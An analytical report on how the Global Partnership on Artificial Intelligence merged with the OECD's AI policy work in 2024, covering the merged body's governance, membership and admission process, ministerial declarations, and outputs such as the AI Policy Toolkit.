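# The OECD–GPAI integrated partnership on AI: what members promised and what has been delivered

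## How GPAI came to merge with the OECD's AI work, 2020 to July 2024

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that cooperate on developing and using artificial intelligence responsibly. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020. In July 2024 it merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris whose 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards, most of them non-binding. The merged body kept the GPAI name, and official documents also call it the "integrated partnership". EU law uses GPAI as an abbreviation for "general-purpose AI", which is unrelated to the partnership.

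Most of the written record of the merger comes from GPAI's Secretariat and the OECD, which both had a stake in the outcome. This matters little for establishing the order of events, because the documents have dates and version numbers, but it matters more for judging whether the merger was worthwhile.

### Two bodies with one host

GPAI began as the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which Canada's Justin Trudeau and France's Emmanuel Macron announced just before the G7 summit of June 2018. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* reports that the panel's mandate followed that December, and that G7 leaders acknowledged the project, by then a "partnership", at Biarritz in August 2019. It also describes the structure Macron set out that October, with one centre of expertise in Paris, another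 in Montreal, and a secretariat at the OECD. On 15 June 2020 the OECD (2020) confirmed that it would host the secretariat and named the founders, including the United States, India, Japan, Singapore and the European Union.

The founders disagreed about how independent GPAI should be from the OECD. Andrew Wyckoff, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), writes that Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel, and valued the OECD mainly for its legal and administrative convenience. The United States at first stayed out. When it joined in 2020, partly to shape GPAI and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, it wanted the secretariat at the OECD so that GPAI would stay close to the OECD's own work. Wyckoff saw this history from the OECD's side. He directed its science, technology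 and innovation directorate for more than a decade, until July 2023, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff* profile.

The OECD's work on AI predates GPAI. In May 2019 its members adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles. This non-binding text sets out five principles for those who build or use AI, on matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and adds five recommendations for governments. The OECD counts it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 drew its own principles from it a month later. GPAI's founders used the same OECD principles as their shared basis. The OECD set up an expert network, ONE AI, in 2020 and a formal Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates meet, in March 2022. According to the OECD, its members and some partner countries nominate people to both, and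 business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also take part.

GPAI had its own bodies working on much the same subject as the OECD. Its Ministerial Council met once a year. An Executive Council of officials met three times a year, gave guidance to the Secretariat and approved the budget, according to a speaker in a session transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023). Some 150 experts did the substantive work in four groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The groups had help from Expert Support Centres, institutes that their own governments fund. According to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, supported the first two groups, and Inria, the French computer science institute, supported the other two. In December 2023 members chose a third centre, at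 Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, for work on generative AI. The OECD hosted the Secretariat and had observer status in GPAI.

GPAI's experts took care to distinguish it from the OECD. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) opens with a notice that GPAI is "a separate entity from the OECD" and that the report gives the experts' personal opinions, not necessarily those of GPAI's members. A year earlier, the experts had praised GPAI's potential as a "curator of independent opinions". Independence in this sense meant that GPAI was outside the OECD and that its experts could publish without first getting governments to agree with them.

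Wyckoff's Brookings commentary is fairly damning about how well GPAI worked. Because the centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work, other members saw the two founders as in control and felt little ownership. Funding the working groups was awkward because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's institute. The Secretariat depended on contributions that members had expected to be small, voluntary or in kind, and staff came and went. The most serious problem, in Wyckoff's account, was disagreement over the mission. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy belonged to governments and that GPAI's job was to supply practical tools for carrying it out. This led to frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs", while governments took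 up OECD work such as a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems.

GPAI's own figures suggest more activity than that. The experts' report for 2023 lists 18 projects that year, and CEIMIA counted 50 deliverables by March 2024 from 28 projects in the GPAI portfolio and its own, 34 of which it classed as applied. But these counts come from the bodies that did the work and measure output, while Wyckoff's complaint was about usefulness. The experts' report also gives some support to the picture of friction. In it, the experts' chair, Inma Martinez, describes a workshop that brought experts and governments together in Montreal in September 2023. CEIMIA had proposed the idea in earlier years, and Martinez writes that the workshop took place because the experts and the centres "fought hard for it".

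### From failed hosting talks to New Delhi

The expiry of a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD forced a decision. The OECD hosted the Secretariat under this memorandum, which ran out in December 2023. The fullest account of what happened is GPAI's concept note on its own future, finalised on 26 June 2024 (GPAI, 2024). Members negotiated over a new memorandum during 2023, but the talks failed, and the note does not explain why. Members then backed a six-month extension of the old arrangement, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to agree on a lasting model.

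Ministers met in New Delhi during this period, on 13 December 2023. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they reaffirmed their dedication to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and did not agree to merge with the OECD. The declaration mentions neither the failed talks nor the extension. It cites the OECD as the source of the AI Principles and lists it with the G20, the G7 and UNESCO among the forums with which GPAI should engage further to "avoid duplication of efforts". At the same summit, the Ministerial and Executive Councils welcomed the chair's proposal to set up a small working group on GPAI's future structure, and the merger came out of that group.

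Eighteen members joined it at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its existing governance and find a Secretariat outside the OECD, or form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The options did not include continuing the arrangement of the previous four years, in which GPAI governed itself and the OECD hosted its Secretariat, presumably because talks on extending it had just collapsed.

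The Executive Council chose the joint body that same day, and sent the working group back to fill in the details. Members asked for a design that would:

- keep GPAI's identity and brand
- foster inclusive participation and representation of countries
- make sure that operations served the members
- make it easy to work with experts, including the support centres, and to produce varied kinds of output

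On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft of the concept note, on condition that the Secretariat clarify the role of the centres. An unnamed member then asked for further clarifications, notably on members' equal standing and budget oversight. The Council discussed some last points on 26 June, approved the text and passed it to ministers for a written procedure, in which governments respond in writing without meeting. The note would count as approved if no minister commented by 28 June.

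Ministers had only two days to consider GPAI's future, although officials had been discussing it since January. But the hosting arrangement had only four days left. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025) dates the official change to 1 July 2024, the day after the extension ended.

The integrated partnership was made public on 3 July, when the Ministerial Council met in New Delhi and online, chaired by India's minister Jitin Prasada. According to the Indian government's release, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (Press Information Bureau, 2024), members reached consensus on GPAI's future "after extensive discussions and deliberations", but the real decision had been made on 7 March. In the New Delhi declaration, GPAI (2024) announced "a renewed vision" through an integrated partnership with the OECD. It attached the 26 June version of the concept note, which suggests that the written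 procedure had not changed the note.

At least one founding member, the EU, completed its approval after the announcement. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that the EU's member states approved the declaration and the concept note on 26 July, more than three weeks later, with all delegations in favour. The notice classes both texts as "non-binding instruments". The merged GPAI is not based on a treaty, and the promises in its founding papers, including those about equality, are political commitments.

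### What members agreed

The concept note joins all OECD members and all GPAI members, 44 at the outset, in one body with three governing organs.

| Organ | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers of all members | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions; expected to meet once a year |
| Plenary | Officials of all members, with stakeholders and the centres as observers | Adopts the work programme and budget, approves publications, decides on new members; meets at least twice a year |
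| Steering Group | Some of the members, plus stakeholders, the centres and the chairs of expert groups | Prepares proposals for the Plenary, about once a month; takes no decisions |

The Plenary holds most of the power. It decides by consensus, either in a meeting or by written procedure, so any member can block a report, a budget or an applicant. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community may speak there but have no say in the decision. India, as GPAI's chair, and the Slovak Republic, which chaired the OECD's working party, were to be co-chairs for the rest of 2024. Serbia, GPAI's next chair, would take over in 2025 with a co-chair chosen by the Plenary.

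The plan merged GPAI's expert group with the OECD's ONE AI network. This brought together GPAI's four working groups and six from the OECD, on subjects such as AI incidents, risk and accountability, and computing and climate. Members nominate the experts, and the Secretariat may invite more to balance disciplines, regions and gender.

The Secretariat drafts a report's outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group for comment, then to the Plenary. The Secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts. The Plenary approves and releases the report, which carries the logos of both GPAI and the OECD and appears on a web page hosted by the OECD. Experts and centres can still run projects outside the official programme, under a separate label and without money from the partnership's budget.

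The new body follows the OECD's rules of procedure, including those on budgeting, though members may agree on specific working methods by consensus. The core budget of the OECD's AI programme, to which all OECD countries contribute, provides most of the money. Members outside the OECD pay an annual fee, which is smaller than the old GPAI contribution. The centres are still funded by their own governments, and the Council's chair normally pays for its meeting. Because OECD rules govern the financing, nobody had to negotiate another memorandum of understanding, the step where the 2023 talks had broken down.

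### The pledge of independence

In December 2023 GPAI's ministers' council promised to strengthen GPAI's independent identity, and in July 2024 it folded GPAI into a joint body that runs on OECD rules, OECD staff and largely OECD money. The drafters in New Delhi evidently saw the tension, because the July text refers back to the pledge, though only in the past tense: ministers recognise the earlier declaration, "where we stated our dedication" to a unique and independent identity. Later in the same sentence they use the verb "reaffirm", but only about a diverse membership.

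Australia, a founder of GPAI and a member of the OECD, supported the merger. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the declaration affirms members' support "to integrate GPAI into the OECD structure", which is blunter than the OECD's (2024) description of two organisations "joining forces".

Members got the safeguards they had asked for, and GPAI kept its name, but independence as such was not among the four priorities they set in March. The most substantial safeguard is equal footing. GPAI's concept note rules out any distinction between OECD and non-OECD members in discussions, decisions or the work programme, and under it Secretariat jobs are to be open to nationals of every member. This was a real gain for countries such as India and Brazil, which could now block a decision within the OECD's AI work as easily as France could. But equal footing governs relations between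 members, and does not make the partnership as a whole any more separate from the OECD.

The merger left the centres with a smaller role. At the launch in 2020, GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave them the job of supporting the working groups' projects and planning the experts' annual plenary. Under the new design, each has a seat on a Steering Group with no decision-making power and observer status in the Plenary. Official statements promised them an "active role", a phrase repeated in the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024). CEIMIA reports that since the merger it has concentrated more on projects associated with GPAI, outside the consensus programme that the OECD coordinates. Its chairman calls the transition a considerable challenge brilliantly met,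 and its annual report credits the change with consolidating GPAI's international reach. The shift in CEIMIA's work is a fact, but the praise is weak evidence, because a centre that depends on public money and wants to stay in the partnership would be unlikely to write anything harsher in an annual report.

The best reply to the objection is that GPAI's independence had limited value. GPAI had been based on the OECD's principles and hosted at the OECD since 2020. Wyckoff, a former OECD director, argues in a piece for Brookings that most members had never controlled GPAI, and that the merger gives them more of a voice, a steadier budget and a direct channel into the policy recommendations that OECD governments negotiate. He is hardly neutral, but his argument about money holds up on its own. He estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed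 for five years. GPAI's members were contributing EUR 54,000 each to the Secretariat, or about EUR 1.6 million a year if all 29 paid. The two sums are not fully comparable, because the centres had their own funding, but if GPAI had left the OECD it would have needed a new host and probably much more money, with less than four months to find both.

That is a good argument that the merger was the better of two options in March 2024, but GPAI still lost independence in two ways. Experts now need every government in the Plenary to agree before they can publish work under GPAI's name, whereas the old expert group could publish its members' personal opinions. The partnership also approves its own budget, but that budget then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's members adopt. India, Brazil and the other members from outside the OECD have no vote on it.

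## Which countries belong and how a new one is admitted

In the summer of 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries, and the European Union took part as well. All 38 OECD members belong, along with eight countries from outside the OECD. The list in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* still includes all 28 countries that made up GPAI before the merger, the United States among them. They came in by four routes:

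| How they came in | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In GPAI before the merger, and in the OECD | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | 22 |
| In GPAI before the merger, outside the OECD | Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore | 6 |
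| OECD members that entered through the merger | Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Switzerland | 16 |
| Admitted in February 2026 | Malta, Saudi Arabia | 2 |

The 16 countries that entered through the merger did not have to apply. GPAI's concept note admitted every OECD member at the time, on the ground that all had adhered to the OECD AI Principles. Thirteen of the 16 are European and three are Latin American, so the European share rose from half of the 28 members to 27 of 44, not counting Türkiye as European. Countries outside the OECD fell from more than a fifth of the membership to about a seventh.

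Published totals range from 44 to 47, depending on the date and on whether the EU is counted as a member. There were 44 countries from July 2024 and 46 from February 2026, and adding the EU gives 45 and 47. The EU was one of GPAI's 15 founders and may chair the Plenary, but the OECD's list marks it with an asterisk because it takes part under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention. In a history of its AI work, the OECD names the EU along with the OECD members and the six other countries but gives the total as 44 "member countries", which is correct only without the EU. *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), the press release from Malta's Ministry for the Economy announcing the country's admission, still gives the membership as 44.

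### Equal footing in practice

The equal-footing rule also covers decisions about new members and observers, so Senegal can veto an applicant just as the United States can. The choice of chairs suggests that members take the rule seriously. India and Slovakia were due to co-chair in late 2024, and Serbia and Slovakia did so in 2025. In February 2026, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea co-chaired the ministers' Council, according to the co-chairs' summary from GPAI (2026). Each pair included one country from outside the OECD, so these countries had half the chairs, well above their share of the membership. Their share of the Steering Group was roughly in line with their share of the membership. The concept note planned a first group of 15 countries and the EU, in which India and Serbia were the only countries from outside the OECD.

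A role in chairing gives the smaller group of six countries some say in setting agendas, which is more than they might easily have ended up with, though it doesn't give them control over the work.

Adherence to the AI Principles was enough to bring in OECD members such as Hungary and Colombia in 2024, but a country that applies now has to show more.

### The application

The OECD's membership page sets out the procedure:

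1. A government emails the Secretariat to express its interest, at any time of year.
2. After a preliminary examination, it may receive an application form, in which it has to show that it meets three conditions.
3. While members consider the application, GPAI may invite the country to take part in meetings and activities.
4. Members receive the form as the country submitted it, and decide by consensus.
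5. If they agree, GPAI invites the country to join, and the country exchanges letters with the OECD to make its membership formal.

The first condition is adherence to the OECD AI Principles, which is easy to check because a government has either adhered or not. The second is a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", both at home and internationally. The page gives no threshold for this and doesn't list what evidence would satisfy it. The third is the capacity to nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform GPAI's work. A country with strong universities and an AI industry will easily meet this condition, but it could be an obstacle for poor countries with few specialists, which might gain most from joining.

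Of the three conditions, only adherence to the principles appears in the concept note, as an example of what members might agree on. Members approved the application process some months later, shortly before February 2025. Applicants must "meet and sustain" all three conditions, which implies that a government could fall short after joining, but the page describes no later check and no way to remove a member. It also sets no deadline for a decision. Members "strive" to consider applications in a timely fashion, but any one of them can delay an application indefinitely.

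A new member also commits to dues of EUR 20,000 a year. The concept note proposed this as an initial rate in June 2024, and it had not changed two years later. The rate is 63% below the old contribution of EUR 54,000. The note attributes the saving to replacing two overlapping Secretariats with one.

The GPAI fee applies only to countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget, which are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The 38 OECD members pay no separate fee for GPAI. Under the concept note, a GPAI member that also takes part in the OECD's working party on AI governance pays only the GPAI fee.

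At the full rate, eight countries would pay a total of EUR 160,000 a year, about a tenth of what 29 members would have paid under the old system. The Secretariat therefore does not depend on these dues, and OECD governments are in effect subsidising the other countries' membership. The fee is also flat, so Senegal owes as much as Saudi Arabia. EUR 20,000 is a small sum for most governments, and the officials and experts needed to take a useful part in the work probably cost much more.

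### Seven expressions of interest

When it announced the merger, the OECD (2024) said that the partnership aimed to welcome new members, "including developing and emerging economies", provided they were committed to the AI Principles. France, Serbia and Slovakia brought ministers together at the French foreign ministry on 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda expressed interest in joining at that meeting, according to a ministry statement quoted in The North Africa Post's *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI* (2025). Morocco had taken only the first of the five steps to admission, so the headline was premature.

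A year later, one of the seven had joined. Malta announced on 13 February 2026 that GPAI had accepted its application, and a week later the Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia together. The other six (Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda) were still not on the OECD's list in early July. In September the OECD still gave the total as 46, so apparently no country had joined or left since February.

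GPAI did not necessarily turn the six down. An expression of interest is not binding, and some of them may never have applied. The OECD's list covers only members, so it does not show whether an application is pending, has lapsed or has met an objection. Saudi Arabia was not among the seven countries that expressed interest in Paris, so it may well have started later than the six and joined before them.

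Romania's interest in joining GPAI was closely tied to its bid to join the OECD. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* quotes Ivan, then Romania's economy and digitalisation minister, as calling OECD accession the country's next national objective and the GPAI meeting an important step towards it. It is unclear whether joining the OECD would also bring Romania into GPAI, because the concept note included countries that were OECD members at the launch but set no rule for those that join later.

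GPAI has made slow progress on its promise to widen its membership, admitting two countries in the first two years. Its record on the kind of country admitted is poor. Four of the seven countries (Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Rwanda) were low- or middle-income, and none of them had been admitted by September 2026. The two admitted were Malta, a rich EU member state, and Saudi Arabia, a high-income oil exporter. The International Monetary Fund groups Saudi Arabia with emerging economies, so the OECD could claim one success on the letter of its pledge. The merger did more for middle-income countries than the application process has, since it brought in Colombia and Costa Rica. Senegal remains the only African member.

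GPAI's ministers were more optimistic. The co-chairs' summary of the February 2026 meeting cites growing interest from around the world and presents the two accessions as the latest sign of "momentum". The summary is GPAI's assessment of its own progress, and it treats interest as well as results as evidence.

GPAI also involves countries that are not members. They can sit in the Plenary as observers if every member agrees, and the Council can invite them to discuss particular subjects. According to Outsourcing Today, France invited 20 other states to the Paris meeting. GPAI is also developing its AI Policy Toolkit with non-member countries. These governments can learn from the work and try to influence it, but they do not have equal footing with members.

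### Saudi Arabia and the human-rights condition

Saudi Arabia's admission is the first real test of the condition that a new member's role in responsible AI be grounded in human rights. According to Saudi Gazette (2026), the Saudi government bases its case on the country's activity in AI policy. Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the state's data and AI authority, said that joining underlined the kingdom's leadership in the responsible use of AI. The newspaper reports that Saudi Arabia has submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's online policy observatory and ranks third globally for contributions. Alghamdi also said that membership would help extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East and strengthen the Riyadh Charter on AI, which covers AI ethics. The newspaper also lists economic motives, including foreign investment and the Crown Prince's Vision 2030 programme.

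The Saudi account uses the words "ethical" and "responsible" but does not mention human rights. A week earlier, Malta's press release had described GPAI as promoting innovation in line with human rights and democratic values. The 60 policies are decent evidence of a proactive role, which is part of the condition, but they are no evidence that the role is grounded in human rights, because a government can submit any number of policies without protecting anyone's rights.

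Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for social media posts, and human rights organisations have condemned the sentences. Whether this counts against an applicant depends on how one reads the condition. If it concerns only a country's work on AI, a government could meet it with AI policies that refer to human rights. On a broader reading, a country's role in AI cannot be grounded in human rights if the state imprisons its critics at home, and it is hard to see how Saudi Arabia could pass.

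GPAI's members have not said which reading they applied. In its summary, the Council welcomes Saudi Arabia and calls for expansion "on the basis of shared values", but does not explain how the country met the condition. The decision required consensus, so even governments that have criticised Saudi Arabia's human-rights record elsewhere did not block it. No independent body assesses whether a country meets the condition, and in practice it keeps out only those countries that some member is willing to block.

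### A second organisation, in Shanghai

Countries that want to join an international AI body now have an alternative to GPAI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier and which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founding members include Brazil and Serbia. Both also belong to GPAI, and Serbia co-chaired it in 2025.

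Senegal also signed, according to the full list in Sputnik Србија's *Русија, Кина, Србија и још 25 држава основале Светску организацију за сарадњу* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but AsiaOne gives the number of African countries as ten, and Sputnik's list reaches ten only with Senegal. Cambodia and Kazakhstan, two of the seven countries that had expressed interest in GPAI, signed as well. *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), from the Cambodian state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, confirms Cambodia's signature, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), but none of them is a GPAI member or one of the seven.

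Analysts cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describe the new organisation as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. GPAI's three conditions do not prevent a country from belonging to both, so signatories such as Cambodia and Kazakhstan could still join GPAI. Signing the treaty is also much easier than applying to GPAI, and the new organisation has no track record yet. Even so, ten African governments signed on the first day, while GPAI has not added an African member since the merger.

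## What ministers promised and what GPAI has produced

The first ministerial Council after the merger met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024 and agreed on a declaration. It is still the fullest statement of what ministers want the merged GPAI to work on but, like the New Delhi declaration, it is a political text with no legal force. The EU's member states approved it on 19 December, a day after the Council of the European Union opened the procedure. The Government of Serbia announced that all 44 member countries and the EU had consented.

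### The Belgrade declaration

In the text published by GPAI (2024), ministers affirm a "continued commitment" to analysis and best practices on employment and labour, data governance and privacy, intellectual property, risk, environmental impacts, sustainable agriculture, biotechnology, and narrowing the global AI divide. Work on the divide was to cover infrastructure, data, gender, and the barriers that people with disabilities face.

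Ministers introduced the list with "such as", so strictly speaking they guaranteed none of these topics. They set no deadlines, named no reports and made nobody responsible for a topic. Their most concrete promise was to meet again in Bratislava, and the Council's chair scheduled that meeting for the end of 2025.

The meeting's summary record, also from GPAI (2024), helps explain why the text is so general. Someone suggested citing the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, answered that the membership was "not fully aligned" and kept to the negotiated text. The record doesn't name the countries that objected. UNESCO had a representative at the meeting, and Begović stressed that it was important to keep working with the agency, so the dispute was apparently about endorsing the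 document. One delegation added in writing that it understood "gender" as the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines it, and another needed more time for approval at home. More than 40 governments had to decide by consensus, and they probably couldn't have agreed on much more than a list of topics without targets.

### The meetings, and the summit planned for Bratislava

The Plenary, where officials make most of the decisions, has met about as often as planned. GPAI's June 2024 concept note called for at least two meetings a year, starting that autumn. The first took place on 12–13 November 2024. The second followed on 10–12 June 2025, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025), and members met again that November. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary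 Meeting* (2026) describes the meeting of 9–11 June 2026 as the fifth. It is the fourth by the dates above, so either GPAI held another Plenary without much publicity or the centre counted differently. The next is due in December 2026.

Ministers have kept to their plan less well. In May 2025 Slovakia told its EU partners that it would host a GPAI summit on 25–26 November, including a Council meeting at which ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). The declaration was to welcome GPAI's recent outputs and set directions for 2026. The agenda included computing power, investment, AI safety, agriculture and jobs.

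There is no sign that this Council meeting took place. As of June 2026, the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, a list of everything ministers have adopted since 2022, still ended with Belgrade. Bratislava did host a large AI event that week, the BratislavAI Forum of 24–26 November. *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (Ščepánová, 2025), a report for the Slovak public broadcaster, says Slovakia's education ministry organised it with the OECD. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists the forum's three parts as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. Ministers and officials from nearly 40 countries attended the education meeting, according to TASR's *Drucker* (2025). None of these accounts mentions GPAI.

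The forum's dates overlap almost exactly with those of the planned GPAI summit, so the forum may have replaced the summit or absorbed part of its programme. Neither Slovakia nor GPAI seems to have explained publicly what happened. GPAI's officials had already met in Paris on 12–14 November, two weeks before the planned summit.

Ministers met once in 2025, in Paris on 9 February. Outsourcing Today reports that Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the conclusions. If that counts as a Council meeting, GPAI kept to its yearly schedule. But the meeting came only two months after the one in Belgrade and added no declaration to the OECD's list.

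The next Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the margins of India's AI Impact Summit. This time it produced a summary by the two co-chairs, Singapore and Korea. The concept note had envisaged that the Council would adopt "a statement or declaration" each year. A chairs' summary usually carries less weight because the chairs can issue one without every delegation agreeing on the wording.

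GPAI's summary gives no reason for the change, and neither does the Korean ministry's account in DigitalToday (2026), which describes talks on accountability, access to computing infrastructure and putting policy into practice. Lack of time at the meeting probably wasn't the reason, since the Councils in Belgrade and New Delhi were both scheduled for two and a half hours. Members may have disagreed, or nobody may have organised drafting sessions like those held before Belgrade, but this is guesswork.

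The summary is more concrete than the Belgrade text in one respect, because it names projects:

- tracking public policy, with new live data on computing capacity and on investment in AI
- improving the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct
- analysing new developments, including agentic AI
- adding open-source tools to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- developing an AI Policy Toolkit
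- examining what AI is doing to agriculture and other sectors

The OECD now states on its *About our work, partnerships and governance* page that the Council meets "regularly". Under the concept note, the Council was expected to meet every year, though members could change the frequency.

### What counts as a GPAI output

A report needs the Plenary's approval before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos. The concept note doesn't require the Plenary to approve online platforms or databases. For these, the Secretariat shows its proposal to the Steering Group and the Plenary, revises it, and asks the Plenary for further input before launch.

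Experts and centres that want to run a project outside the official programme tell the members through the Secretariat. Members then have three weeks to comment on the proposal and on the use of GPAI's name. The note mentions no veto. The separate label for such projects is in use. The slides of NICT's *Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) bear the words "Associated with" and call the event a "GPAI Associated Project".

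The OECD says its OECD.AI website serves both GPAI and OECD governments, so a paper's appearance there does not show whether it went through GPAI's Plenary or is purely the OECD's work.

### The AI Policy Toolkit

The toolkit is an interactive website that helps governments identify which AI policies they lack and see what other countries have done. The OECD released the first version on 2 June 2026. An official starts with a six-part questionnaire on governance, research and investment, energy and computing power, data, adoption, and skills. For each measure, such as a national strategy or a training programme for civil servants, the official answers "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". Each part takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes, according to the OECD's FAQ page, *AI Policy Toolkit*. The site then lists the gaps but doesn't score or rank the country.

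From there the user can search for examples. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the technical documentation, describes a collection of 2,297 policy initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions, along with 1,808 OECD publications and 58 blog posts. Examples from the user's own UN regional group appear first. The user chooses one document and asks questions about it. A language model answers from that document alone, and the relevant page appears beside the answer so the user can check it. The designers decided against summarizing several documents at once because errors in those summaries are harder to spot.

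Governments had considerable influence on the design. Delegates from OECD and GPAI countries sent written comments in late 2025, the team interviewed 14 officials and development agency staff, and there were four regional workshops, two in Thailand and one each in Costa Rica and Kenya. An early draft followed the OECD AI Principles one by one, but officials found it unclear where some questions belonged and did not want anything that looked like a compliance audit. The team therefore switched to the six policy areas, which match how ministries divide their work. This makes the toolkit easier to use but means it won't show whether a government is following the principles it has signed.

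A bigger weakness is that governments submit the examples voluntarily, and the Secretariat doesn't check whether the policies were effective. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, argues in an article for the OECD (2026) that governments need "concrete, comparable examples of how others made them work", but an official can learn that another country set up an AI regulator, and how, without learning whether it did any good. Examples from poorer countries and from outside the OECD are also scarce for some policies, though those countries are among the main intended users.

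The OECD acknowledges that it released the toolkit without a full test from start to finish, and it planned such tests for the second half of 2026. It also acknowledges that the first version works only in English and has no sections on particular sectors such as health or agriculture. Bogantes, whose government hosted one of the workshops and helped organise the launch, set a fair test for the toolkit. By mid-2027, she expects concrete cases in which it helped a country put principles into practice.

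It is hard to say whose product the toolkit is, but it is best described as an OECD product that GPAI members helped to shape. Bogantes traces the idea to the OECD's ministerial meeting in 2025 and writes that the OECD released the toolkit "under" GPAI. The invitation to the launch, the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the "OECD/GPAI AI Policy Toolkit", while the FAQ page asks users to cite OECD.AI as the author. GPAI members commented on the toolkit and their ministers listed it as a key project, but there is no public sign that the Plenary formally approved it. As an online platform it didn't need approval, and the Plenary's June meeting began a week after the launch. The toolkit is also the clearest response so far to the Belgrade promise on the global divide.

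### Agentic AI and the centres' own projects

GPAI's role is clearer in the work on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Tokyo centre runs this project with the OECD Secretariat as part of the official programme. Preparations were under way in June 2025. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes a workshop that November where the centre presented its plan to collect examples of how organisations use such systems, and experts asked for a wider range of countries and themes.

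On 13 February 2026 the OECD published a paper on what the term means. According to an OECD publications list (2026), the paper identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The case studies took longer. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that a week later the centre's head, Yuko Harayama, could only update ministers on the choice of companies and the scope of the survey. In June she presented an analysis of interviews with companies and other organisations in several countries to the Plenary.

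The merger was supposed to make this kind of cooperation possible, with a centre doing the fieldwork and the Secretariat linking it to OECD definitions. However, agentic AI was not on the Belgrade list. Adding it may have been sensible because the subject had become more pressing, but its addition shows that the list did little to determine the programme.

The associated projects are smaller and mostly bring people together. The centres have run innovation workshops in Montreal, Paris, Tokyo and, in May 2026, Rio de Janeiro. They have also run Student Communities, a scheme in which students study how AI affects work and society. The Tokyo workshop of May 2025 drew more than 170 participants from 41 countries, who drafted ideas such as a consortium for multilingual and multicultural AI. Over 90% of the 76 people who answered a survey afterwards were satisfied, though their satisfaction reflects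 the event more than its results. When asked why the workshop was worth attending, 36% cited meeting experts they didn't know, and only 15% cited building consensus on issues for future GPAI and OECD meetings.

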